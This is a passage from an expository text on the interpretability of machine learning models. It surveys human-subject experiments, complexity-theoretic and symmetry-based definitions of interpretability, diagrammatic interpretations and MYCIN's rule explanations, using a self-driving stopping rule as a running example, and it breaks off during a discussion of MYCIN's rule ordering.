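The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that saw no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. As the researchers had expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

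To test whether people noticed a model's errors, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model's prediction was $1,050,000 for the bathrooms + $726,000 for the area − a constant $260,000 = $1,516,000. The second and third bathrooms added $700,000, which few buyers would pay for them in a one-bedroom flat. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who couldn't. They again made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced by $541,000. People with no model did better on that apartment than those who had one.

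A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they had heard of the model, and seeing the formula then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its errors. The fourth, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the model's predictions. As in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected the model's errors less well, but the difference essentially disappeared when a red message warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

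Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, in which people attend to the formula and overlook the odd apartment. The other is anchoring, in which people stay near a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people who understood the formula had just written down a guess close to its inflated prediction when they estimated the price. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, and anchoring on that lower number would have helped them estimate the price. Anchoring on their own guesses can't explain the fourth experiment, because nobody made such a guess. Overload fits all four experiments, but the researchers inferred it from the pattern of results and didn't measure what people paid attention to.

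So a model can be easier to simulate without its errors being easier to notice, because people can simulate it by following the formula but have to think about the apartment itself to notice an error. The same might happen with the driving controller. A safety driver whose screen shows "no red light, no pedestrian: go" can predict the car's next move perfectly, but may be less likely to check the crossing herself. The experiments don't establish this, since they tested members of the public using one kind of linear model on one familiar task.

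The formula did help the researchers find the error. They saw from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms and used this to design the strange apartments. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Unlike the participants, whose task was to estimate a series of prices, the researchers had time, training and a reason to look for a weakness.

### Checking that rules are safe

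An inspector who approves a set of rules has to judge every behavior the rules allow. For example, a rule might say "whenever the network reports a pedestrian, the car is stationary at some moment in the next five seconds." A car that brakes at once satisfies this rule, but so does a car that drives over the crossing and stops on the far side. An inspector who considers only the first case will approve a rule that allows the car to kill a pedestrian.

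Engineers often write requirements like this in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must be true at which times, and they often call the result interpretable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. None of the papers had tested it on anyone except its own authors.

They then ran their own test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person judged 30 specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. It was invalid if no plan could satisfy it, or if some plan satisfied it but still allowed the team to lose. Participants saw the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

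Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about the ones that allowed a loss, which a safety inspector most needs to catch. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

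Neither the format nor the complexity of a specification had a significant effect on accuracy, though the specifications were all fairly short (17 to 49 symbols) and longer ones might have made a difference. Participants preferred the English text but did no better with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

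Participants in earlier experiments, all of whom had some training, did better than the capture-the-flag participants, but on easier questions. Siu and colleagues report that students in a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer correctly interpreted symbols in the specification language Z 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. In work by Greenman and colleagues, students and researchers judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. Judging one sequence is like following one path through a decision tree, while judging a specification means considering all the paths.

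With only 13 experienced participants, the experiment can't show much about experts. All the participants were new to the task and could earn at most $50, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply the figures directly to real robots. Still, they are right that the result counts strongly against calling formal rules interpretable without saying for whom and for what purpose.

### Learning from the machine

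Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed in 1988 a test of whether people can learn from what a machine has learned. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) gives his three criteria, each of which includes the one before:

- weak machine learning, in which a system's predictions improve with more data;
- strong machine learning, in which the system also provides what it has learned in symbolic form;
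- ultra-strong machine learning, in which people who receive those symbols understand them and their consequences, and then perform better than people who have studied only the training data.

The driving controller meets only the weak criterion. Its rule is symbolic, but engineers wrote it, so it doesn't express anything the system learned. The bank's three-rule list meets the strong criterion because a program found the rules in past loans. To test the list against the ultra-strong criterion, the bank could ask some loan officers to study it and others to study the past loans, then compare how well the two groups judge new applicants. The test measures skill at lending, so officers who had learned to imitate a bad list perfectly would fail.

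Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, ran a test of this kind with inductive logic programming, a method that learns rules about relations from examples. These systems sometimes invent an intermediate concept. A system learning "grandparent" from facts about mothers and fathers might invent a relation p1, meaning "mother or father of", and define a grandparent as the p1 of a p1. A reader has to work out that p1 means "parent". In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that people's comprehension depended on the complexity of the learned program and on whether it contained anonymous symbols like p1.

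In the second experiment, participants couldn't learn a relational concept from examples by themselves, but they could correctly apply the definition that a system called Metagol had learned. Muggleton and colleagues infer that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once stated. This is good evidence for the value of readable rules, though applying a definition correctly is close to forward simulation and doesn't show that people could later use the concept without the definition.

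A readable theory can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai and colleagues (2020) taught people simple two-person games, with or without a theory that a machine had learned. Compared with people who taught themselves, learners given a theory did significantly better when it fell within a "cognitive window", meaning roughly that people could take it in and use it, and significantly worse when it fell outside. Both theories were symbolic, so both would satisfy Michie's strong criterion. Expressing a theory in symbols therefore doesn't guarantee that it will help people.

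Language models have raised the question again, because they can turn almost anything into fluent prose. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) measured people's predictive performance instead of asking how well they thought they had understood. It concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy". The result covers one strategy and the models of 2025, and explanations from newer models may work better. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes the ultra-strong criterion as a central objective for AI systems that do research, because it makes the quality of an explanation an empirical question. It also warns that a language model's persuasive account of a discovery may not be the real basis for its conclusion. Michie's test can't detect this by itself, because an account that teaches scientists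 something true will improve their performance whether or not the system reached its result that way.

### Participants and interfaces

A sceptic could object that these experiments measure the participants and the display as much as the model, so the resulting score is hardly a property of the model. Lage and colleagues excluded well over half of their recruits, and in their pilot studies the position of boxes on the screen, the colour of the text and the order of "if" and "then" all affected speed and accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues removed a significant difference between two models by adding a short message.

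If interpretability is relative to an audience, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it, then a good measure of it should vary with the audience. A test that always gave formal-methods researchers and car passengers the same score would miss differences between them. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expect people's needs to depend on their experience and on how long they can spend on an explanation.

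This answers the objection about participants, provided that the participants resemble the intended audience. Excluding people who fail a practice test is reasonable when studying what slows down competent readers, but their failures are relevant to whether the public can use the rules at all. Lage and colleagues believe, however, that many of those who failed were just rushing to get paid.

The reply is weaker for the interface, because the colour of the text is not a fact about the audience. But people always see a model through some display, even if it is only a printed rule. The score therefore measures a combination of model, display, people and task, and a comparison between models is fair only if the other three stay the same. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came close to this standard by giving everyone the same apartments and predictions. Slack and colleagues did not fully meet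 it, because they showed their trees as diagrams and their other models as worksheets. The diagrams may explain part of the trees' lead.

Asking people how well they understand a model is easier than testing them, but their answers are a poor substitute for a test. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, yet they followed both models' predictions equally closely. The capture-the-flag participants preferred a format that didn't help them. Ratings did follow response times in the experiments by Lage and colleagues, but that may be partly because people who finished sooner in effect earned more per hour, as the researchers acknowledge.

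A more serious difficulty is that people can perform well without understanding. A passenger who has ridden in the car for a year can predict that it will stop at red lights without having seen the rule or knowing that there is a network. Someone who does understand a model may also fail a test through a slip in arithmetic. Testing people on unfamiliar cases, changed inputs and cases that the model gets wrong makes it harder to succeed without understanding, because experience of ordinary journeys is little help with them. Such tests also reveal differences between tasks that a single score would hide. For example, passengers might predict 99 stops out of 100 from the dashboard, while safety drivers watching the same dashboard notice only half of the pedestrians the network has missed.

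## Formal definitions of interpretability

Some researchers have looked for mathematical definitions of interpretability that would let them prove general claims such as "decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks", which experiments with people can't prove. Under one definition, a type of model is more interpretable if answering questions about its outputs takes less computation. Under another, a model is interpretable to a person if its outputs agree with the predictions of that person's mental model.

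### Three questions about an output

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses software to accept or reject papers. An author asks why the software rejected their paper. The editor could say that the software would have accepted it with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. She could say that the software rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font below 11 points, whatever else it contains. Or she could say that it accepts only one in 20 papers that don't cite the journal.

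To make these answers precise, Barceló and colleagues treat a model as a function M that takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. An instance x is one particular list of n input values. For the driving rule, n is 2, x is again the pair (r, p) of reports on red lights and pedestrians, and M(x) = 1 means "stop". The editor's answers correspond to three queries:

- Minimum change: the smallest number of values in x that someone has to flip to get an instance y with M(y) ≠ M(x).
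- Sufficient reason: a set of values in x such that every instance y with the same values has M(y) = M(x). The most informative is the minimum sufficient reason, which has the fewest values.
- Counting completions: someone fixes some inputs, leaves the others open, and counts the ways of filling in the open ones that make M output 1.

The first two have these answers for the driving rule:

| r | p | Output | Minimum sufficient reason | Minimum change |
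|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | stop | r = 1 alone, or p = 1 alone | 2 (flip both) |
| 1 | 0 | stop | r = 1 | 1 (flip r) |
| 0 | 1 | stop | p = 1 | 1 (flip p) |
| 0 | 0 | go | r = 0 and p = 0 together | 1 (flip either) |

One report is enough to explain any stop, but both are needed to explain why the car drove on. In the first row, the reason for the stop is short even though the change needed to reverse the decision is large. "The light was red" fully explains the stop, but the car would still have stopped at a green light because of the pedestrian.

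To count completions, suppose someone knows only that r = 1. Both ways of filling in p lead to "stop", so the count is 2 out of 2. If they know only that r = 0, the count is 1 out of 2, and if both inputs are open, it is 3 out of 4. These fractions are probabilities only if each open input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. That assumption is unrealistic here, because real cars don't meet a red light or a pedestrian in three out of four images.

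### Cost as a measure of interpretability

Barceló and colleagues compare types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer these queries. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes, of which five matter here:

- Polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. By convention these problems are easy.
- NP: whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether flipping at most five inputs can change a network's output. The evidence is a set of flips, and the computer checks it by running the network.
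- coNP: whenever the answer is no, there is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether a given set of values is a sufficient reason, because one counterexample refutes it.
- Σ₂ᵖ: the same as NP, except that checking the evidence may itself be as hard as a problem in NP or coNP.
- #P: the task is to count the pieces of evidence, instead of finding out whether there are any.

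A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any problem complete for NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ or #P, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Now let Q be a query, and let C₁ and C₂ be two types of model, such as all decision trees and all neural networks. C₁ is "strictly more c-interpretable" than C₂ with respect to Q if answering Q for C₁ is a problem in some class K₁, answering it for C₂ is at least as hard as everything in a class K₂, and K₁ is strictly easier than K₂. (The "c" stands for complexity.)

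Barceló and colleagues apply this definition to perceptrons, multilayer neural networks, and decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin. In the version they use, no path tests the same input twice, and ordinary decision trees are a special case.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
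| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a given sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The table mostly supports what researchers already believed. Multilayer networks are harder to query than decision diagrams in every row, and harder than perceptrons in every row except the last. Neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons are easier to query overall, because finding a minimum sufficient reason is harder for decision diagrams, while counting completions is harder for perceptrons.

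In a perceptron, each input's contribution to the total doesn't depend on the other inputs. Suppose a perceptron outputs 1 when 5a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 6, and all four inputs are 1. To find a minimum sufficient reason, a program ranks the inputs by their contributions and fixes them in order, starting with the largest. If only a is fixed, the total could fall to 5, which is too low. If a and b are fixed, it can't fall below 8, so two values are enough. No single value is enough, because none contributes more than a. The same method works for a perceptron with thousands of inputs.

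The inputs to a decision tree can't be ranked this way, because a test matters only on some branches, and the value of fixing one input depends on which others are fixed. The path that an instance follows through the tree is always a sufficient reason, but it may include redundant conditions, so it may not be the smallest one. To find the smallest, a program may have to try combinations of inputs, and with 50 inputs there are already about 10 billion sets of ten. Better methods can avoid much of this work, but Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for plain trees.

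Counting is easy for a tree because each instance reaches exactly one leaf. A leaf reached after d tests covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of the 2ⁿ instances. In the driving tree, "red light" leads to "stop" after one test and covers two instances, and "no red light, pedestrian" covers one, for a total of 3. For a perceptron, counting is like counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit, and nobody knows a quick general method for that. The difficulty is milder than the table suggests, because perceptrons whose weights are small whole numbers have a quick exact method and the rest have quick approximations. Barceló and colleagues show that multilayer networks have neither, under standard assumptions.

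Under this definition, whether a tree is more interpretable than a weighted sum depends on what the user wants to know. The weighted sum is better for finding the shortest possible reason for a decision, while the tree is better for finding how often the model refuses people with a given feature.

The classes in the table are too coarse to separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer theory of complexity to prove that networks with 6 layers are strictly more c-interpretable than networks with 36, with respect to minimum change. This result holds only for networks whose weights have limited precision, and it depends on an unproven assumption about the finer classes. All of these queries concern single outputs, but *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to a model's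 overall decision logic.

### Votes among models

Many practical systems combine several models by voting. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the difficulty of computing explanations. It uses the same queries and adds the Shapley value, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. To calculate it, the inputs are fixed at their values one at a time while the rest vary at random. An input's Shapley value is the amount by which fixing it changes the average output, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be fixed.

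Suppose the driving rule is applied to a red light with no pedestrian. With nothing fixed, v is 3/4. Fixing r = 1 first raises v to 1, a gain of 1/4. Fixing p = 0 first lowers v to 1/2, and then fixing r = 1 raises it to 1, a gain of 1/2. The Shapley value of r is the average of these two gains, 3/8. By the same method, p gets −1/8, because the absence of a pedestrian counts against stopping. The two values add up to 1/4, the difference between the actual output, 1, and the average, 3/4.

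In the next table, "easy" means polynomial time, and "harder" means complete for Σ₂ᵖ.

| Query | One tree | A fixed number of trees | Any number of trees | One linear model | Several linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard from two models |
| Minimum change | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard from two models |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Harder | Easy | Harder, with a proof for five models |
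| Counting completions | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Shapley value | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Two linear models are enough to make the problem computationally hard because together they can test for an exact total. If one outputs 1 when a sum is at least 100 and the other outputs 1 when it is at most 100, both output 1 only when the sum is exactly 100. Checking whether any input makes both output 1 therefore means checking whether some of the weights add up to exactly 100. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues base their proof on it.

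Tree ensembles are easier to query because each instance reaches one leaf in each tree, and those leaves determine the vote. A program can check all mᵏ combinations of leaves for k trees with m leaves each. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which a computer handles easily, but 50 such trees give 10¹⁰⁰. Bassan and colleagues prove that ensembles remain hard to query even when every member has a small fixed size, if the number of members can grow. They advise designers who care about interpretability to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

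They find no such gap for neural networks. A program can quickly rewrite a vote among several networks as one larger network. The vote is therefore the same type of model as its members and, by this measure, no less interpretable than a single network.

### Easy for a computer, unclear to a person

The definition covers only the time needed to find a reason, not its length or the meaning of its terms, so a query can count as easy even if nobody can use the answer. For example, if a bank has removed the names of the 10,000 columns in a linear score, a program can rank the contributions and print a minimum sufficient reason in a fraction of a second, but that reason might list 4,000 anonymous columns.

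The advice to use a few deep trees has a similar weakness. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each give 10⁹ combinations of leaves, while 20 trees with four leaves each give 4²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹². The three large trees therefore take less computation to query by this method. But they contain 2,997 tests in total, while the 20 small trees contain 60, which fit on a page. Someone who wanted to read the whole system would probably prefer the small trees.

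Correct answers can also mislead people. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) discusses an applicant whose bank tells her that she would have got a loan with £5,000 more salary and two pets. This may be the smallest change that would reverse the model's decision, but buying pets would not make her more likely to repay. A higher salary might also come with a different job and different savings, which could change the model's other inputs.

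Both teams separate computational difficulty from human understanding. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they say their results depend on which queries they chose. Bassan and colleagues distinguish computational interpretability from the more usual concern with what people understand. Computational difficulty still matters because it affects whether people can get guarantees about a model's decisions. An applicant can use the statement "three missed payments were enough for refusal, whatever else was in your file" without knowing anything about the tree behind it, but the bank can guarantee its truth only if a program can check every other possible file. Even when such guarantees are easy to compute, they may not be short or meaningful.

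How hard the driving controller is to query depends on what counts as the input. If the inputs are the network's two reports, any query can be answered by checking the four possible combinations. If the inputs are the pixels, the rule doesn't make queries easier. For example, if the network never reports a red light, the car stops exactly when the network reports a pedestrian, so any question about the controller becomes a question about the network. As a class, controllers of this design are therefore at least as hard to query as the networks inside them.

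That still doesn't prove that this particular camera network is hard to query. Complexity results concern the worst cases in a type of model as the models grow, and one network of a fixed size might have a structure that makes it easy to query. Barceló and colleagues name this worst-case focus as a limitation.

### Translating and predicting

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, put a person into the definition. Let m be the model, and let h be a function that represents how a user predicts the model's outputs. Let τ (tau) be a translation from the model's numbers into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user, through that translation, if

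τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

For the driving rule, this condition is a square with two routes from the top left corner to the bottom right:

```
   (r, p)  ------- the rule computes ------->  1 or 0
      |                                           |
  translate                                   translate
      |                                           |
      v                                           v
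the reports   ---- the person predicts ---->  "stop" or
 in words                                       "go"
```

The first route runs the rule and then translates its output. The second translates the reports and then lets the person predict. Mathematicians say that the square commutes if both routes always end at the same place. For a passenger who knows the rule, they do:

| (r, p) | Rule's output | Output, translated | Reports, translated | Passenger's prediction |
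|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | stop | red light, pedestrian | stop |
| (1, 0) | 1 | stop | red light, no pedestrian | stop |
| (0, 1) | 1 | stop | no red light, pedestrian | stop |
| (0, 0) | 0 | go | no red light, no pedestrian | go |

Another passenger may believe that the car stops only for red lights. She would predict "go" in the third row, so the square doesn't commute for her in that row, though it does in the other three. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so they would call the rule partially interpretable to her.

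The idea of a translation comes partly from mathematical logic. In 1953 Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson defined one theory as interpretable in another if some translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second. The square also resembles an informal definition by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results, although the square doesn't cover efficiency.

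### Why correct prediction is not enough

In January 2026, most of the same researchers published a longer definition in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026). They require an interpretable model to have four "symmetries", meaning transformations that preserve some structure. One is the square, which they name inference equivariance. They call a user's ability to predict the output "essential (but not enough)" and give three reasons why it falls short, each of which leads to another symmetry.

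One reason is that nobody can check the square for every possible image. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require information invariance, which means that the model must pass its input X through a much smaller summary Z that keeps everything relevant to the output Y. In symbols, H(Z) ≪ H(X) and I(Y; X | Z) = 0. Here H is entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify a value, and the second condition means that X adds no information about Y once Z is known.

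The driving controller meets this requirement if the network's reports are plain yes-or-no values. The reports then carry at most two bits of information, and anyone who knows them can learn nothing more about the decision from the image, so there are four cases to check instead of 10³⁰.

Another reason is that a translation may be wrong even though every prediction is right. The driving rule treats its two inputs alike, so a passenger who reads r as "pedestrian" and p as "red light" will still predict every stop. Barbiero and colleagues respond with concept-closure invariance, which depends on their definition of a concept. A concept pairs a set of sentences with a set of scenes. The scenes must be exactly those of which all the sentences are true, and the sentences must be exactly those that are true of all the scenes. In an example with four street scenes, A has only a red light, B only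 a pedestrian, C both and D neither. "Pedestrian" paired with B and C is a concept, but "pedestrian" paired with B alone is not, because the sentence is also true of C.

A translation is sound if the new sentence is true of the same scenes as the old one, so replacing "pedestrian" with the French "piéton" is sound. If the network outputs p = 1 for scenes A and C, then reading p as "pedestrian" is unsound, and someone has to compare the outputs with the scenes to find this out. The comparison may still miss the error if the available scenes don't distinguish the two meanings. The 2025 paper connects this problem with reasoning shortcuts.

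The remaining reason is that many different models can give the same outputs. A stored table with four rows, the formula r + p − r × p, and a huge network trained to copy the table would all pass the test of the square. A user who predicts their outputs perfectly may know nothing about how they work inside. Barbiero and colleagues address this by requiring structural invariance, which means that the model must come from a family the user can reason about, such as weighted sums or rules in which increasing some input never lowers the output.

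Their example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The same function could run a warning lamp that lights up when exactly one of a car's two cameras reports a pedestrian. A student who can think only in weighted sums gives the cameras weights a and b, and predicts that the lamp is on when the weights of the reporting cameras add up to more than a threshold t. The lamp is off when neither camera reports, so t must be at least 0. It is on when either camera reports alone, so a and b must both be greater than t. Then a + b is also greater than t, so whatever the weights, the student wrongly predicts that the lamp is on when both cameras report. A researcher who also allows functions with a bend can predict the lamp correctly, so the model is interpretable to her but not to the student.

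This requirement only partly solves the problem of identical outputs. Barbiero and colleagues represent a model as a conditional probability distribution, which gives the probability of each output for each input. The stored table and the huge network have the same distribution, so in this representation they are the same model. They differ only in the families from which their designers chose them. Barbiero and colleagues rule out models that use an unrestricted deep network to get from concepts to the output because, they argue, this family has no well-defined structure. This rule is sensible for designers, but an inspector who sees only the distribution cannot apply it.

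### The four symmetries and the camera network

The stopping rule meets all four requirements for a passenger who understands "or", provided that r and p mean what their labels suggest. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that checking the square from the summary Z is "equivalent but more tractable" than checking it from the full input X, but this is true only for a person who receives the same summary as the rule. If a witness at the crossing sees someone in the road, she predicts "stop", but if the network inside the controller gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.1, the car drives on. The square that starts from the street then fails to commute, even though the square that starts from Z commutes in all four cases.

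In principle, concept-closure invariance covers this failure, because a network that misses a pedestrian has applied the concept to the wrong set of scenes. A model that met all four requirements exactly would have no such misses. But a small table cannot show that a model has none, because there are as many scenes as before. The symmetries usefully narrow the difficulty from the whole controller to the translation of two symbols, but the engineer must still examine the same network.

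The same requirement applies to rule-based systems. Barbiero and colleagues consider even a short decision tree uninterpretable if it tests individual pixels, because a pixel doesn't correspond to any human concept.

### A diagram with labels

Tull and colleagues define an interpretation in terms of a model's parts. They use category theory, which studies processes and how they combine. They draw a model as a diagram whose wires stand for variables and whose boxes stand for the processes connecting them. The diagram gives the abstract structure, and a separate mapping assigns each wire and box an implementation, such as a set of numbers or a neural network.

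An interpretation maps parts of the model to human terms. Its abstract half labels wires and boxes, so a wire might be labelled "brightness". Its concrete half labels particular values, so 0 on that wire might be labelled "dark" and 1 "bright". The two halves have to agree wherever both apply, but neither has to cover everything. Tull and colleagues describe their work as closest to Lipton's decomposability, under which every part of a model has an intuitive meaning.

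The driving controller can be drawn as a short diagram. A wire for the image enters a box for the network, two wires for r and p run from there to a box for the rule, and a wire for the decision comes out. Every part of this diagram can have a label, including the network's box, which an engineer might label "detects red lights and pedestrians". At this level the controller has what Tull and colleagues call a complete interpretation. If the engineer draws the neurons inside the box, most of the new wires have no label. Tull and colleagues similarly point out that a classifier as a whole has a simple meaning, since it assigns each input a class label, but that people may not be able to interpret how it does this without opening it up. A claim that all the parts of a system are interpretable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how finely the system has been divided.

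Labelled diagrams allow several forms of explanation that a single unlabelled box doesn't. The image affects the decision only through r and p, so the colour of the sky can't matter unless it changes one of them. An engineer can also replace a box and follow the effects, for example by replacing the network with two hand-operated switches to test the rule. Tull and colleagues add "rewrite explanations", which use known equations to simplify part of the diagram step by step. One such equation for the driving rule is "if r = 1, the output is 1 whatever p is", which is also the sufficient reason from the first table.

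Barbiero and colleagues use much of the same mathematics as Tull and colleagues, but they list that work among earlier efforts that offer neither a formal way to verify interpretability nor principles for designing interpretable models. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is not fully formal, because they have not specified what makes a term "human-friendly". A manufacturer could label a wire "pedestrian" or "activation of unit 4,017", and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

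### The person as a given

The four symmetries have a similar gap. Barbiero and colleagues describe a user by the structural properties of her mental models and "assume" these properties "to be given", although almost everything in the definition depends on them. The 2025 paper acknowledges that any function is interpretable in principle, because some h and some τ will always make the square commute. If h could be any function, it could be a copy of the camera network, which would then be perfectly interpretable to a user who thought exactly as the network computes. The definition excludes a function only when h describes what real people can do.

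Finding that out takes experiments, such as the prediction studies described earlier. A single function may also describe a person poorly. The student who can think only in weighted sums is a simplification, since most students would understand "exactly one camera" once someone put it into words.

The definition also sets no time limit. Given a week and a calculator, the student could predict the output of a weighted sum of 10,000 named inputs, so the square would commute even though the model isn't simulatable. Requiring Z to be much smaller than X is a sensible start, but "much smaller" sets no threshold, and a summary can be a thousandth of the size of an image and still be far too large to keep in mind.

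Barbiero and colleagues consider an objection they attribute to Murphy's 2023 machine learning textbook, that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. They reply that three of their four symmetries refer explicitly to a human, so the definition can be universal in form and still vary with the user and the task. The reply is partly right, since anyone who uses the definition has to name a user. But a manufacturer that simply declares that its passengers think "stop if either" is assuming that the square commutes. It can find out whether they really think so only by asking them.

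## Rule-based systems

The driving rule has met almost every definition so far, but it has only two conditions. Engineers have built systems with thousands of rules, and people call those transparent too. The usual argument for doing so has four steps:

1. A person can understand each rule.
2. So a person can understand the whole rule base.
3. So a person can understand the system that uses it.
4. The symbols in the rules mean what their names suggest.

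If all four steps hold, the system is transparent. The third is doubtful when a neural network supplies the facts the rules work on, and the fourth fails if "pedestrian" stands for something other than a pedestrian. The first two concern only the rules, and much of the evidence about them comes from the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s.

### What a rule says and why it is right

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose antibiotics. Its designers wanted it to explain its reasoning. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions.

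When MYCIN prompted a doctor to enter whether a patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences), the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed the rule that needed the answer and the conclusion it would support. Each further WHY moved one step up the chain of reasoning. The answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed, which would help determine whether the patient had received steroids, which would help identify the organism causing the meningitis.

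William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, tried to use the same rules to teach medical students, through a program called GUIDON. It went badly. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article from 1983, traces the trouble to things that the rules left out. His best-known example is this rule:

"If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

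The medical expert system MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. Anyone can apply the rule. It exists because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN's rule base contained nothing about bones or teeth, so the program could report that it had used the rule but not why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he had known what all the words meant and still couldn't see why the rule was right.

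The missing reason matters most in cases that the rule's author didn't foresee. Suppose a seven-year-old has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only drug available. A doctor who knows that the rule exists because tetracycline stains children's teeth may well prescribe it anyway, but a doctor who knows only the rule can't tell whether the drug would kill the child.

Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules into four kinds. The first three identify an organism by its properties, follow from definitions, or state common knowledge about the world, such as that male patients are not pregnant. These rules need little justification, and it is usually enough to say which kind a rule is. The fourth kind rests on a causal argument, often about how an earlier problem leads to a disease, so the reader needs more than the rule itself to understand why it holds.

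The programmers left out reasons that physicians themselves had trouble giving. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they normally thought through. The intermediate steps are the same from one patient to the next, so an expert doesn't need to go over them each time. Clancey also doubted that rewriting the rules in causal terms would fix the problem. Doctors can't directly confirm some of the steps, such as the route that bacteria took through the body, and often deduce them from the diagnosis afterwards. Someone who always reasoned through the causal model would also be slow at ordinary cases, so the rules were short and useful partly because they omitted the reasons.

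The first step of the argument is therefore true if understanding a rule means being able to apply it and knowing what its terms mean, as in Lipton's simulatability and decomposability, but often false if it means knowing why the rule is right. The tetracycline rule meets the first standard, but it meets the second only for people who already know the medicine. The difference is easy to miss with the driving rule because everybody knows why cars stop for pedestrians.

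### What the order of the conditions does

The order of conditions in a MYCIN rule mattered, even though "A and B" means the same as "B and A" in logic. Rule 543 had four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four held, the rule gave some support to *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria as possible causes.

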